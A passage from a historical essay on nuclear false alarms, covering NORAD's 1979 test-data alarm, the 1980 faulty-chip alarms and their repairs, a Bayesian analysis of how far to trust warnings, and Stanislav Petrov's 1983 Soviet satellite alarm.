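NORAD launched ten fighters. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that the whole continental interceptor force went on alert. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, the US government later told its NATO allies that none of the fighters carried nuclear weapons and that commanders recalled them within a few minutes.

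The National Emergency Airborne Command Post also took off from Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. This was a modified Boeing 747 from which the president could direct a nuclear war if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board. In a real attack, taking off would have protected the aircraft and its communications equipment, but someone would still have had to reach the president by other means.

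Brown included both launches among the problems that needed correcting, and told Carter that officials were reviewing the procedures for air defence and command aircraft.

### The "wrong tape"

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives the usual explanation for the alarm, which is that a technician mistakenly put a training tape into an operational computer. Newspapers printed similar accounts within days of the incident, based on Pentagon briefings.

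The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing software on its new 427M computer system, and the simulated attack "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The U.S. Space Force likewise describes a scheduled software test that simulated a third world war and was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. The data may well have come from a tape, since the State Department told NATO that part of a test tape had been transmitted by mistake. But a planned test whose output went to the wrong place calls for a different remedy than an operator picking up the wrong reel.

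Investigators never established how the data reached the live display. A review board like those that investigate aircraft accidents spent four months on the problem and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. General James Hartinger, by then NORAD's commander, sent the board's report to the Air Force chief of staff in March. Hartinger (1980) wrote in his covering letter that the exact failure, which involved a component called the Message Generator Recorder, "could not be replicated". He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

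Brown was more definite about the cause. In the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a June memorandum to Carter, he contrasted that summer's faults with the November alarm, which he thought could be traced to improper test procedures. This is compatible with Hartinger's letter if he meant only that nobody should have run the test on equipment connected to the warning system, but it does not explain how the test data got into that system.

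### Whether nuclear forces went on alert

Accounts conflict more sharply on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no aircraft with nuclear weapons had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear force. The State Department told NATO the same. But the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that the bomber and missile forces "went on full alert".

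The disagreement may be partly about what counts as an alert. PBS reports that the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning of a massive attack. This is consistent with Brown's statement, since a crew can receive a warning without an order to raise its readiness. Some later writers may also have confused the November 1979 incident with one in June 1980, when a faulty chip produced further false warnings and SAC did send its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

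Brown's denial is open to doubt because, according to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's duty officer had instructions until June 1980 to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of a missile attack. If those instructions applied in November, a display of several hundred missiles should have led him to alert the force. He may have held back because he saw the anomalies within the first minute, or the instructions may have been introduced after November. Brown may also have left something out. He had a political interest in the denial, because his memorandum ended with suggested answers for Congress, the press and allies, the first of which was that the strategic nuclear forces had never been activated.

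Yet Brown told Carter openly about the bomber crews in June 1980, so he is less likely to have concealed the same thing seven months earlier. Two government documents from the month of the alarm both say that the nuclear forces did not go on alert, and the accounts that contradict them came much later. Brown's version is therefore more credible, though the government's statements were not always accurate. Scott Sagan found that the message to NATO wrongly attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert. The wording is ambiguous, however, and may refer only to the minutes before officers confirmed that the data were false.

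### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known scene comes from Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and the targets, and to check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he assumed that everyone would be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

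Gates blames exercise tapes for the false alarm, which would put the call in November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Inter Press Service, 2019) gives that date, as did the National Security Archive in 2012. UPI (2019) puts the alarm at 3 a.m., but chronologies of nuclear accidents usually place it at 8.50 a.m., which would rule out a call in the middle of the night.

In March 2020 the Archive published more documents, including a note by Odom on a Pentagon conference call of 3 June 1980: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". That month Kimball revised his essay to reflect the new documents and moved Brzezinski's call to 3 June. In the revised version he still attributes the call to simulation software, which caused the November alarm.

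The June date fits better in some respects. The first false display that night appeared at SAC at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time. It showed two missiles, then 200, and after six minutes 2,020 more. This resembles the jump from 250 to 2,200 in Gates's account. The threat assessment conference ended at about three o'clock. A man recalling the night years later might easily have confused the two alarms and attached the more famous explanation to the wrong one.

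The records from June do not support the dramatic part of the story either. Brown wrote that duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning, because the sensors showed nothing. Brzezinski wrote to Carter about the computer fault the next day, in *Missile Warning Incident*, and did not mention being woken. On 6 June, Odom referred to the conference call again in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), also without mentioning a call to Brzezinski. These omissions do not prove there was no call, and an adviser might prefer not to record how close he had come to phoning the president.

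Another incident may have contributed to Brzezinski's story. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a call that Odom received on 3 October 1979. The Pentagon told him that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon, and he later wrote that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A coastal radar had mistaken a spent rocket body in low orbit for a launch. Brzezinski certainly heard about this from Odom, and his own story also includes Odom, an early-morning call and a few minutes to act.

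Brzezinski probably received an alarming call at some point, since Gates is reporting what Brzezinski said and had no obvious reason to invent it. The claim that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter rests on Brzezinski's memory alone. It is weak evidence of how close the United States came to launching, especially as Carter would still have had to make his own decision.

### Brezhnev's protest

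The newspaper reports alarmed Moscow. On 13 or 14 November, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, delivered Carter a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev wrote that news of a false attack signal must cause "extreme anxiety" to any head of state, and that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He asked what kind of mechanism could allow such incidents. He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown about the alarm when it happened.

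American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev meant it. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called the message the first move in a propaganda campaign. NATO was to decide in December whether to station new nuclear missiles in western Europe, and he expected the Soviet Union to use the alarm to turn public opinion against the missiles. He wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, saw no need to answer. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside Shulman's argument.

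Shulman also thought the Soviet worry reasonable. In a State Department memorandum of 16 November (1979), he asked whether Americans would not be concerned if a similar false alert in the Soviet Union had sent up a dozen planes. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He had also noticed that the procedures did not provide for anyone to notify the secretary of state of an all-out attack.

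The harder line prevailed, partly by accident. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance approved a version of the reply that Shulman considered insulting. Vance reportedly disliked it, but he did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a State Department official read the reply to a Soviet diplomat. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. The Soviet embassy later answered that it had not wanted polemics and that its concern was "profound and natural".

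Brezhnev's complaint about notification had some basis, because the US procedure kept the president off the line until a missile attack conference. Senator Hart raised the same question when he visited NORAD that winter. Officers told him they had seen a very high probability of a false warning almost from the start. That is a sensible reason not to wake a president, since an early call would take up his time with weak evidence and might push him towards a decision. But it offered little reassurance to a Soviet leader, who could see American aircraft taking off without knowing what the officers on the telephone had concluded.

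### Test data again, March 1980

Brown told Carter that the possibility of another such incident "has been eliminated". The remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. Within four months, test data had twice entered the warning system as real.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both errors. On 5 March, engineers were testing the new Pave Paws radar station on the west coast, which was not yet in service. The first two simulations ran correctly, but in the third, the station's computer treated one simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD, which convened a missile display conference a minute later.

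The next day's error occurred during a large planned test involving a DSP satellite, NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. A switch at the satellite's ground station in Australia was in the wrong position, so the station sent test data as real data. The two accounts written on 7 March differ on who made the mistake. According to the Joint Chiefs' draft, the operator in Australia was at fault, while William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that staff at Buckley, a base in Colorado, had given the operator the wrong instruction.

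Officers recognised both errors quickly, and no forces reacted. For the second test, the organisers had briefed every participant 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights at NORAD to mark the test, and kept an open telephone line between the command posts. The rule about advance warning therefore guarded against misunderstanding, but did not keep the test data out.

Brown's claim remained true in a narrow sense, because neither of the March errors came through NORAD's test computer. But they were in one respect more worrying than November's. Both sets of false data came from sensor stations, including one for the satellites that had helped expose the simulated raid by showing no attack. Officers comparing a direct feed from that station with NORAD's display might have seen the two agree. They would then have had to rely on the radars, or on knowing that a test was in progress.

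Perry promised changes to the software and procedures, and sent an assistant secretary to NORAD to look for further corrections. A more thorough solution was to test new software on a separate computer not connected to the warning system. NORAD had already asked for such a computer, but the request was refused for lack of funds. A week after the March errors, when Hartinger reported on the November alarm, he still listed a separate test facility as something to be done.

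## The faulty chip of June 1980 and the repair of the warning system

NORAD was still waiting for its separate test computer when false warnings went out again, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. The cause this time was a failing circuit in a communications device, not test data. The circuit made messages report missiles when they should have reported none. The alarm on 3 June lasted 33 minutes, longer than a Soviet ICBM would have taken to arrive, although officers concluded within the first few minutes that the data were false.

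### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time, the display at SAC's command post in Nebraska showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which said it had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent all the alert crews to their bombers and tankers and told them to start the engines, so that the aircraft could escape if the attack was real.

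The display soon cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then missiles appeared on the displays again, first at SAC and later at the Pentagon. The times below come from Brown's account in the Defense Department memorandum of 7 June and Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper.

| Minutes after the first display | What happened |
| --- | --- |
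| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends its crews to their aircraft |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference; the display then shows 220 ICBMs that have already landed |
| About 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
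| 26 | Pacific Command begins launching its airborne command post |
| About 28 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The Pacific aircraft took off only after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and the National Security Archive says it stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post nearly took off too. According to a Pentagon fact sheet of 4 June, it had taxied into position near Washington when the submarine missiles disappeared from the Pentagon's display, and the senior watch officer held it there.

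Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that three observations had exposed the error. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers on the displays did not change in any sequence that a real launch would produce. The command posts were also receiving very different information, although they should all have had the same data.

It is harder to explain why the alarm lasted so long. Brown told Carter on 13 June that the right people had recognised the false indication within two or three minutes, yet the Pentagon called its first conference at minute 14 and then raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater describe this second conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. It was an odd way to do that, because such a conference also sets off measures to protect the forces, and this one put an aircraft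 in the air. Brown's account suggests a simpler reason, that more missiles had appeared and the duty officer wanted NORAD's formal judgement.

The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after officers decided that the data were false. They wondered whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. Checklists help people under great pressure, but the senators doubted that anyone could write one for every case.

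### How a line check turned into an attack

NORAD sent messages continuously to SAC, the Pentagon, the alternate centre at Fort Ritchie and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa, so that each could tell whether its line was working. These line checks had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a communications multiplexer turned NORAD's results into messages and assembled the line checks. When one of its integrated circuits failed, it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, which explains the jump on SAC's display.

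NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a missile, so its officers could answer SAC correctly. But they could not see what their equipment was sending. The random fault produced contradictions that officers could spot by comparing displays over the telephone, whereas the test data of November 1979 had looked the same at several command posts.

Some of the numbers do not fit this explanation. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the alternate centre's showed 9,000, each for about six seconds. On 6 June, the Pentagon's display showed six missiles. The figures 9,000 and 6 contain digits other than 2 and 0, and the declassified accounts do not explain them.

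Newspapers soon reported that a 46-cent chip had caused the alarms, but officials were less certain at first. By mid-June the Pentagon's task force considered the circuit the most likely cause, and in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. Engineers from Ford Aerospace eventually concluded that the chip was responsible, and they and three laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason it failed. NORAD's test results are weak evidence against this conclusion, because intermittent faults are often hard to reproduce. The circuit had also already failed three times in the same computer configuration.

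### The repeat on 6 June

After the first alarm, NORAD added software to catch the false data. It also put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to reproduce the error and find its source. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the equipment was still connected to the command posts and the new software did not catch the error in time. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. A few seconds later, displays showed six missiles at the Pentagon and 2,020 at Fort Ritchie.

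The Pentagon convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first display. NORAD formally reported no attack about ninety seconds later, and the conference was over by minute four. Officers had seen the same fault three days before. Since then, the command posts had kept a secure telephone line open so they could overrule a false display at once.

SAC nevertheless sent its crews to their aircraft again and had them start the engines. It ended its alert only at minute 17, perhaps because false numbers kept appearing until minute 14. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) defended this kind of reaction. He reminded Carter that SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but that all of them now waited on the ground and could not survive a strike unless their crews reacted to every warning, however unlikely. He added that there was "no chance" that anyone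 would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data.

### Seven conferences a day

Hart and Goldwater counted the emergency conferences from January 1979 through June 1980. Officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, or about seven a day in total. They also held four threat assessment conferences but no missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president.

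| Period | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |
| Total | 3,703 | 147 |

Real objects caused two of the four threat assessment conferences: the falling rocket body of October 1979 and the Soviet training missiles of March 1980. Computers caused the other two, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, lists a fifth conference on 6 June. This is probably a mistake, since a White House memorandum from that day says officers had contained the alarm without a threat assessment conference.

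The figures have two weaknesses. NORAD kept no record of faults in computers and communications equipment before June 1980, though its staff thought such faults produced false information two or three times a year. The number of higher-level conferences depended on officers' judgement as well as on events. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the Pentagon's operations officer should technically have called Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, into the October conference. Officers considered doing so but kept the conference at the lower level.

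### How much to believe an alarm

These counts allow a rough estimate of how likely a single alarm was to be real. The estimate uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before new evidence arrives by how many times more likely that evidence is in a real attack than in a false alarm.

Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack in a given year was 1 in 1,000, and that a real attack would certainly have led to a threat assessment conference. Four false alarms in eighteen months is about 2.7 a year, so the odds that any one alarm was real were about 0.001 to 2.7, or 1 to 2,700.

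Now suppose a second kind of sensor also reports an attack. Assume it would do so in 95 per cent of real attacks and in only one false alarm in a thousand. Its report is then 950 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, so the odds of an attack rise to 950 to 2,700, a probability of about 26 per cent. The alarm would still probably be false, even though two independent sensors agreed.

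In a grave crisis, the yearly chance of an attack might be 1 in 10. The starting odds would then be about 1 to 27, and the same evidence would make the probability of a real attack about 97 per cent. This difference comes entirely from what officers believed about Soviet intentions before the alarm, which no satellite could measure, and not from better sensors. The officers would not have needed to think war was likely, because a rate of 1 in 10 a year is only about 1 in 260 over a two-week crisis.

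The calculation also assumes that the second sensor's errors are independent of whatever caused the first alarm. If a small share of false alarms came from a fault that affected both channels, such as simulated data entering a computer that processed both, the second channel would always report those alarms too, and a match between the channels would be much weaker evidence.

| Share of false alarms caused by a common fault | How many times likelier agreement is in a real attack | Probability of a real attack, at 1 in 1,000 a year | Probability of a real attack, at 1 in 10 a year |
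| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 950 | 26% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 86 | 3% | 76% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.4% | 26% |

If one false alarm in ten had a common cause, agreement between channels would be only about nine times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm. In the crisis, an officer who thought the channels were independent would be 97 per cent sure of an attack when the correct figure was 26 per cent. The common cause need not be a fault. In March 1980 there were real missiles for both satellites and radars to detect, and the doubt was about where they would land.

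On 3 June the sensors showed no attack, which was also evidence that the alarm was false. Under the same assumptions, a second sensor is about twenty times more likely to detect nothing in a false alarm than in a real attack. Even at the crisis rate, that would reduce the chance of a real attack to about 1 in 530. This helps to explain why officers could dismiss the June alarms so quickly, and why they needed a way to check the sensors without going through the faulty equipment.

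In this example, only the number of alarms comes from the record, and four is a small sample. The rate of false alarms might also rise in a crisis, when forces on both sides move more and officers take ambiguous signals more seriously. False alarms can also come close together. After three false displays in ten days, an officer would have good reason to doubt the fourth, and Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored".

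Odom wanted the president to depend less on such judgements. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a June memorandum to Brzezinski, he called for forces and command systems that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his choosing and not in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". He compared the existing war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which assumed a short war and which nobody could reverse once they had begun.

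### The repairs

NORAD stopped sending its line checks in the format used for attack warnings. The new message reported only the state of the communications system and had no space for a number of missiles, so a corrupted digit could no longer make a routine check look like an attack, whichever component had caused the error.

Engineers also added checks on the contents of messages. In a cyclic redundancy check, the sender calculates a short code from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation to detect changes made in transit. But a code calculated after the faulty circuit had inserted its 2s would have matched the wrong number, and the check would have missed the error. NORAD therefore added programs that followed each message through every step of its preparation and compared the input with the output.

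A new display in NORAD's command post showed what NORAD was sending to the other command posts, and an alarm sounded if an outgoing message reported attacking missiles. GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every warning from NORAD's computers before it appeared on the other posts' displays. In a real attack, this approval would use up some of the warning time.

SAC also changed its rules so that its duty officer no longer had to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's information with data that came directly from the sensors. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report to Brown, mentions new procedures that the Joint Chiefs' staff explained to the commands on 12 and 13 June. Government reviewers still withheld the procedures when they released the report in January 2025,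 but the NORAD talking paper describes SAC's part of them. SAC would not raise its readiness until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or direct data had arrived from the infrared satellites, or from the Pave Paws coastal radars if the satellite data were unavailable.

The new rule conflicts somewhat with Brown's argument that the bombers had to react to every warning, however unlikely. The satellites would normally report a launch almost at once and SAC received their data directly, so the bombers would lose valuable minutes under the rule mainly if those direct links had failed.

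The off-site test facility addressed the cause of the November alarm by letting engineers test software, including simulated attacks, without using the live system. It was a working equivalent of the NORAD computers, housed in a separate building in Colorado Springs, and it cost $16 million. Officials approved the purchase in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The facility began limited operation on 29 September 1980.

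In the meantime NORAD ran its warnings through a backup computer with different hardware and software, which avoided the faulty multiplexer. Brown acknowledged that NORAD would lose some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. The backup also sent the same information to every command post, which was more orderly but removed one of the clues that had exposed the June fault, the differences between displays. If the backup made a mistake, every display might show it, as in November.

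### Separating the warning from the response

Four Air Force commands shared management of the warning system. SAC managed and maintained the sensors, a second command ran the communications, a third developed new equipment, and the fourth, which NORAD's commander also headed, interpreted the results. Hart and Goldwater found this division disturbing, although they saw no evidence that it had contributed to the June alarms. The senators wanted one commander to be responsible for the equipment, and SAC's commander was one of the two obvious candidates.

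Giving SAC the whole task would have made one command responsible both for deciding whether an attack was happening and for controlling the bombers and missiles that would respond. Hart and Goldwater advised against this. They wrote that the two tasks would fall at the same moment of extreme pressure but required different considerations. Nobody they asked disagreed, but they admitted that there had been little or no formal study of the question and that their conclusion was intuitive.

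The events of 3 June partly support their intuition. SAC's controller had to protect aircraft that might have only minutes to escape, so he had good reason to act on a doubtful warning. NORAD's officers had no bombers to save and could concentrate on whether the missiles existed. If one officer had held both jobs, the need to act early might have influenced his view of the evidence. But the separation was never complete, because SAC could start its engines before NORAD gave a formal judgement.

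Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, went further and told the secretary of state that there was no serious risk of a mistaken launch. He wrote that the computer performed only "a burglar alarm function" and had no direct role in a decision to retaliate. He was right about who held authority, but he left out the alarm's indirect role. It would determine when the president received a call, what he heard first and how many minutes he thought he had.

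### What the auditors found

The White House and the Pentagon disagreed about who should investigate. On 5 June, Brzezinski told Carter that William Perry would lead a panel of experts in a review of the whole system. Odom wanted an outside commission because he thought the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to examine the problem alone. By July he had changed his mind about outside scrutiny, or at least about involving the president. In *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (Odom, 1980), he argued against a White House study, partly because it could start "debates we cannot win" about the weaknesses of the command system.

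In a 1981 audit, GAO traced the false alarms to faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. It considered the new test facility and message format adequate remedies for those failures, but it found deeper problems in the 427M system. The system contained 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use standard military computers that were not designed for real-time work. NORAD had to postpone 49 of its missile warning requirements because the machines lacked the capacity. At one stage eight contractors were building the system under four contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The system was due to reach initial operational capability, a milestone short of full operation, in November 1981, five years late.

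Hart and Goldwater had blamed slow purchasing rules, complaining that the military bought warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers. GAO found no evidence that the rules were to blame. NORAD had acquired the computers in the usual 34 months, and the delays came afterwards, while contractors and staff were getting the system to work. Jack Brooks, the congressman who requested the audit, had an interest in this finding because the purchasing law was named after him, but the timetable supports it.

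The warning centre also lacked an uninterruptible power supply. Lightning shut down all the computers for more than an hour in the late 1970s, according to officials quoted in the newspaper report *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'* (1981). Pentagon officials said GAO's criticism was exaggerated because backup computers were available, but other officials called the backup antiquated.

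Some of these problems had solutions by 1985, when Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, testified to Congress. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) reported that NORAD would have an uninterruptible power supply that November. Without one, a commercial power failure shut the system down for five or six minutes, most of the seven minutes that Blair's timeline gives a president to decide. NORAD had also added systems so that the failure of one segment no longer stopped everything. In 1981 the Joint Chiefs had released NORAD from the order to use standard computers, but the old machines were still running. The Pentagon had promised to replace them by 1987 and now expected the new ones in 1992 at the earliest.

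The command posts still did not process data identically, so they could reach different assessments of the same attack. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained. In June 1980 a disagreement between displays had been a useful sign of a fault. Such disagreements would be much less useful if working computers also produced them, and they might lead officers to doubt a warning of a real attack.

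Bowsher thought the earlier false alarms had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", whereas Hart and Goldwater had insisted that the country was nowhere near starting a nuclear war. Both can be right, because bomber crews did start their engines but nobody came close to ordering an attack. Bowsher also told Congress that "false events have not stopped". Blair, whose later work the National Security Archive cites, found that the warning system continued to fail after 1980 but the failures no longer set off alert measures. If Blair is right, the repairs did more to stop false data from triggering alerts than to keep it out of the system.

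## The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 and Stanislav Petrov

The American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 began in computers and communications equipment, so officers could dismiss them by checking what the satellites and radars had detected. The Soviet alarm in the early hours of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because the new warning satellites themselves reported missiles rising from the United States, and the radars could not yet confirm or refute the report. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite control centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Journalists and film-makers later called him the man who saved the world. He was right about the alarm, but what is known of Soviet launch procedure makes it doubtful that a different judgement would have started a war.

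### How Oko watched the missile fields

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye". They looked past the edge of the Earth at the sky above the American missile fields, whereas American DSP satellites look down from above the equator. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains that each Oko satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that carried it from about 600 km above the Earth to about 39,700 km twice a day. Near the top of this orbit, it viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, and a missile that had climbed high enough showed up as a bright point against black space. One satellite could watch the fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four.

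RussianSpaceWeb's *US-K and US-KMO constellations* attributes the choice of orbits to technical difficulties. A sensor looking straight down has to pick out a missile's exhaust against sunlit cloud, snow and land, which is harder than finding it against empty space. Podvig accepts that Soviet sensors were a limitation, but thinks other factors mattered as much. Oko only had to detect ICBMs launched from American territory, because planners did not consider submarine missiles a serious threat to their silos. A satellite fixed above the Americas would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet soil. The early satellites also lasted only about two years on average, too short to justify the more expensive launch into a fixed position above the equator.

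The grazing view also reduced false alarms. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust glow strongly at certain infrared wavelengths, and that the same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb those wavelengths. Sunlight reflected from low cloud or snow near the edge of the Earth crosses a long stretch of air on its way to the satellite, and the air absorbs most of it. The air also absorbs the missile's light until the missile has climbed to between 10 and 40 km, depending on the wavelength. The designers accepted that the satellites would miss roughly the first minute of a missile's flight.

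Oko was unreliable in its early years. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that blew it up if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military nevertheless put the system on combat duty in 1982. Forden and colleagues write that nine satellites were in orbit on the night of the alarm, but the launch and failure dates in Podvig's history suggest that only seven were working.

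### Sunlight on high cloud

The usual explanation for the alarm is a rare alignment of the sun, a satellite and a missile field. According to Forden and colleagues, the satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382, near the top of its orbit. They write that a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have met the sun when the alarm sounded.

Cloud normally scatters sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one point. Near the equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high cloud reflected a much stronger beam towards the sensor, as a mirror would. High cloud also lies above much of the air that would normally absorb the reflected light. As different clouds caught the sunlight in turn, the computer could have registered one launch after another.

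Forden and colleagues could work out where the satellite and the sun were, but they call the high cloud over Montana a "guess". Other accounts support the role of sunlight and add a failure on the ground. Podvig's history attributes the alarm to software that did not properly handle reflections from the sun, and RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter them out had failed. The Sun Journal says that a military panel found numerous other faults in Oko and blamed technicians in Moldova who had assembled its computers.

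The Soviet response is weaker evidence for Forden and colleagues' explanation of the alarm than it first appears. In 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping a warning satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it viewed the missile fields from a second angle. Forden and colleagues consider this consistent with their explanation. But Podvig's chronology shows that the Soviet Union had tested such a satellite in 1975, and that in 1981 it registered positions for several more, the first of which it planned to use from 1982. The Soviet Union was therefore already planning for a second angle before the alarm, though the alarm may have made it more urgent.

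A semi-official Russian history places the alarm in July 1983, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig's website, which says this is probably an error. If July were right, an alignment peculiar to the equinox could not be the cause. On balance, sunlight is the probable cause, and the high cloud remains a plausible assumption.

### The night of 26 September

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 km south-west of Moscow. The satellites sent their images directly to the station, and computers on the ground searched the images for launches. Each satellite also carried smaller telescopes with a wider view, and operators watched the pictures from these telescopes on screens as a supplementary check.

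Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen displayed the word "launch". Petrov recalled in the BBC interview *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About a minute later it reported a second launch, and then three more.

| Minutes after the first alarm | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The computer reports one launch; Petrov and his staff spend about 15 seconds in shock |
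| 1 to about 5 | The computer reports four more launches, and its alert changes from "launch" to "missile strike" |
| Between 2 and 5 | Petrov reports a false alarm |
| About 15 | Radars could first have detected warheads from a real ICBM attack |
| About 30 | ICBMs would have landed |

The time of Petrov's report is uncertain. He told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called after two minutes. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), summarizes an earlier Washington Post interview and gives a little under five minutes for his decision. Accounts of the wait that followed also differ. It was 15 minutes according to the Sun Journal and 23 according to the BBC interview. The shorter wait would have ended around the time the radars could have detected something, and the longer one close to the time of impact.

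Sources also disagree about what the rules required of him. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, says that he had to report any alarm to the main warning centre, whose staff would compare it with data from other sensors, and that assessing the alarm was not his job. Forden and colleagues write that his centre was responsible for validating satellite warnings before forwarding them. Petrov told the BBC that the decision was his, but that the protocol required him to base it on the computer's readings.

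The introduction to the BBC article says that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later in the article he telephones the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction. He probably could not have hidden the alarm. Podvig writes that the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, especially when it had detected more than one launch, and according to the Washington Post interview, the alert reached the General Staff without him. His superiors therefore probably had the warning already, and his call gave them a reason to disbelieve it.

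The radars could not help Petrov yet, because they gave at most 15 minutes' warning and would have shown nothing during the first five minutes of a real attack. The BBC mentions "satellite radar operators" who told him they had registered no missiles, but these were probably the people watching the satellite pictures. The Soviet Union had also built over-the-horizon radars to detect launches early. PIR Center says the main warning centre would have checked them, but Podvig's history concludes that they never played a significant part in the system. Petrov therefore made his decision without dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by a second type of sensor.

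### Why he doubted the alarm

Petrov's most memorable reason for doubting the alarm was the number of missiles. According to PBS, his superiors had told him repeatedly that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, and he reasoned that nobody would start one with only five missiles. This was a judgement about American strategy that the satellite data could not confirm. It might have misled him if a real attack had begun with a few missiles aimed at command posts or radars. It also depended on the fault showing so few missiles. PBS suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles, as the test data at NORAD did in 1979.

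Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new and he knew it had flaws. The strength of the alert made him more suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer accepted it, and he doubted that a signal could pass all of them in those circumstances. The "highest" rating probably measured how well the light matched the program's description of a missile, and it could not show whether something the programmers had overlooked might produce the same match.

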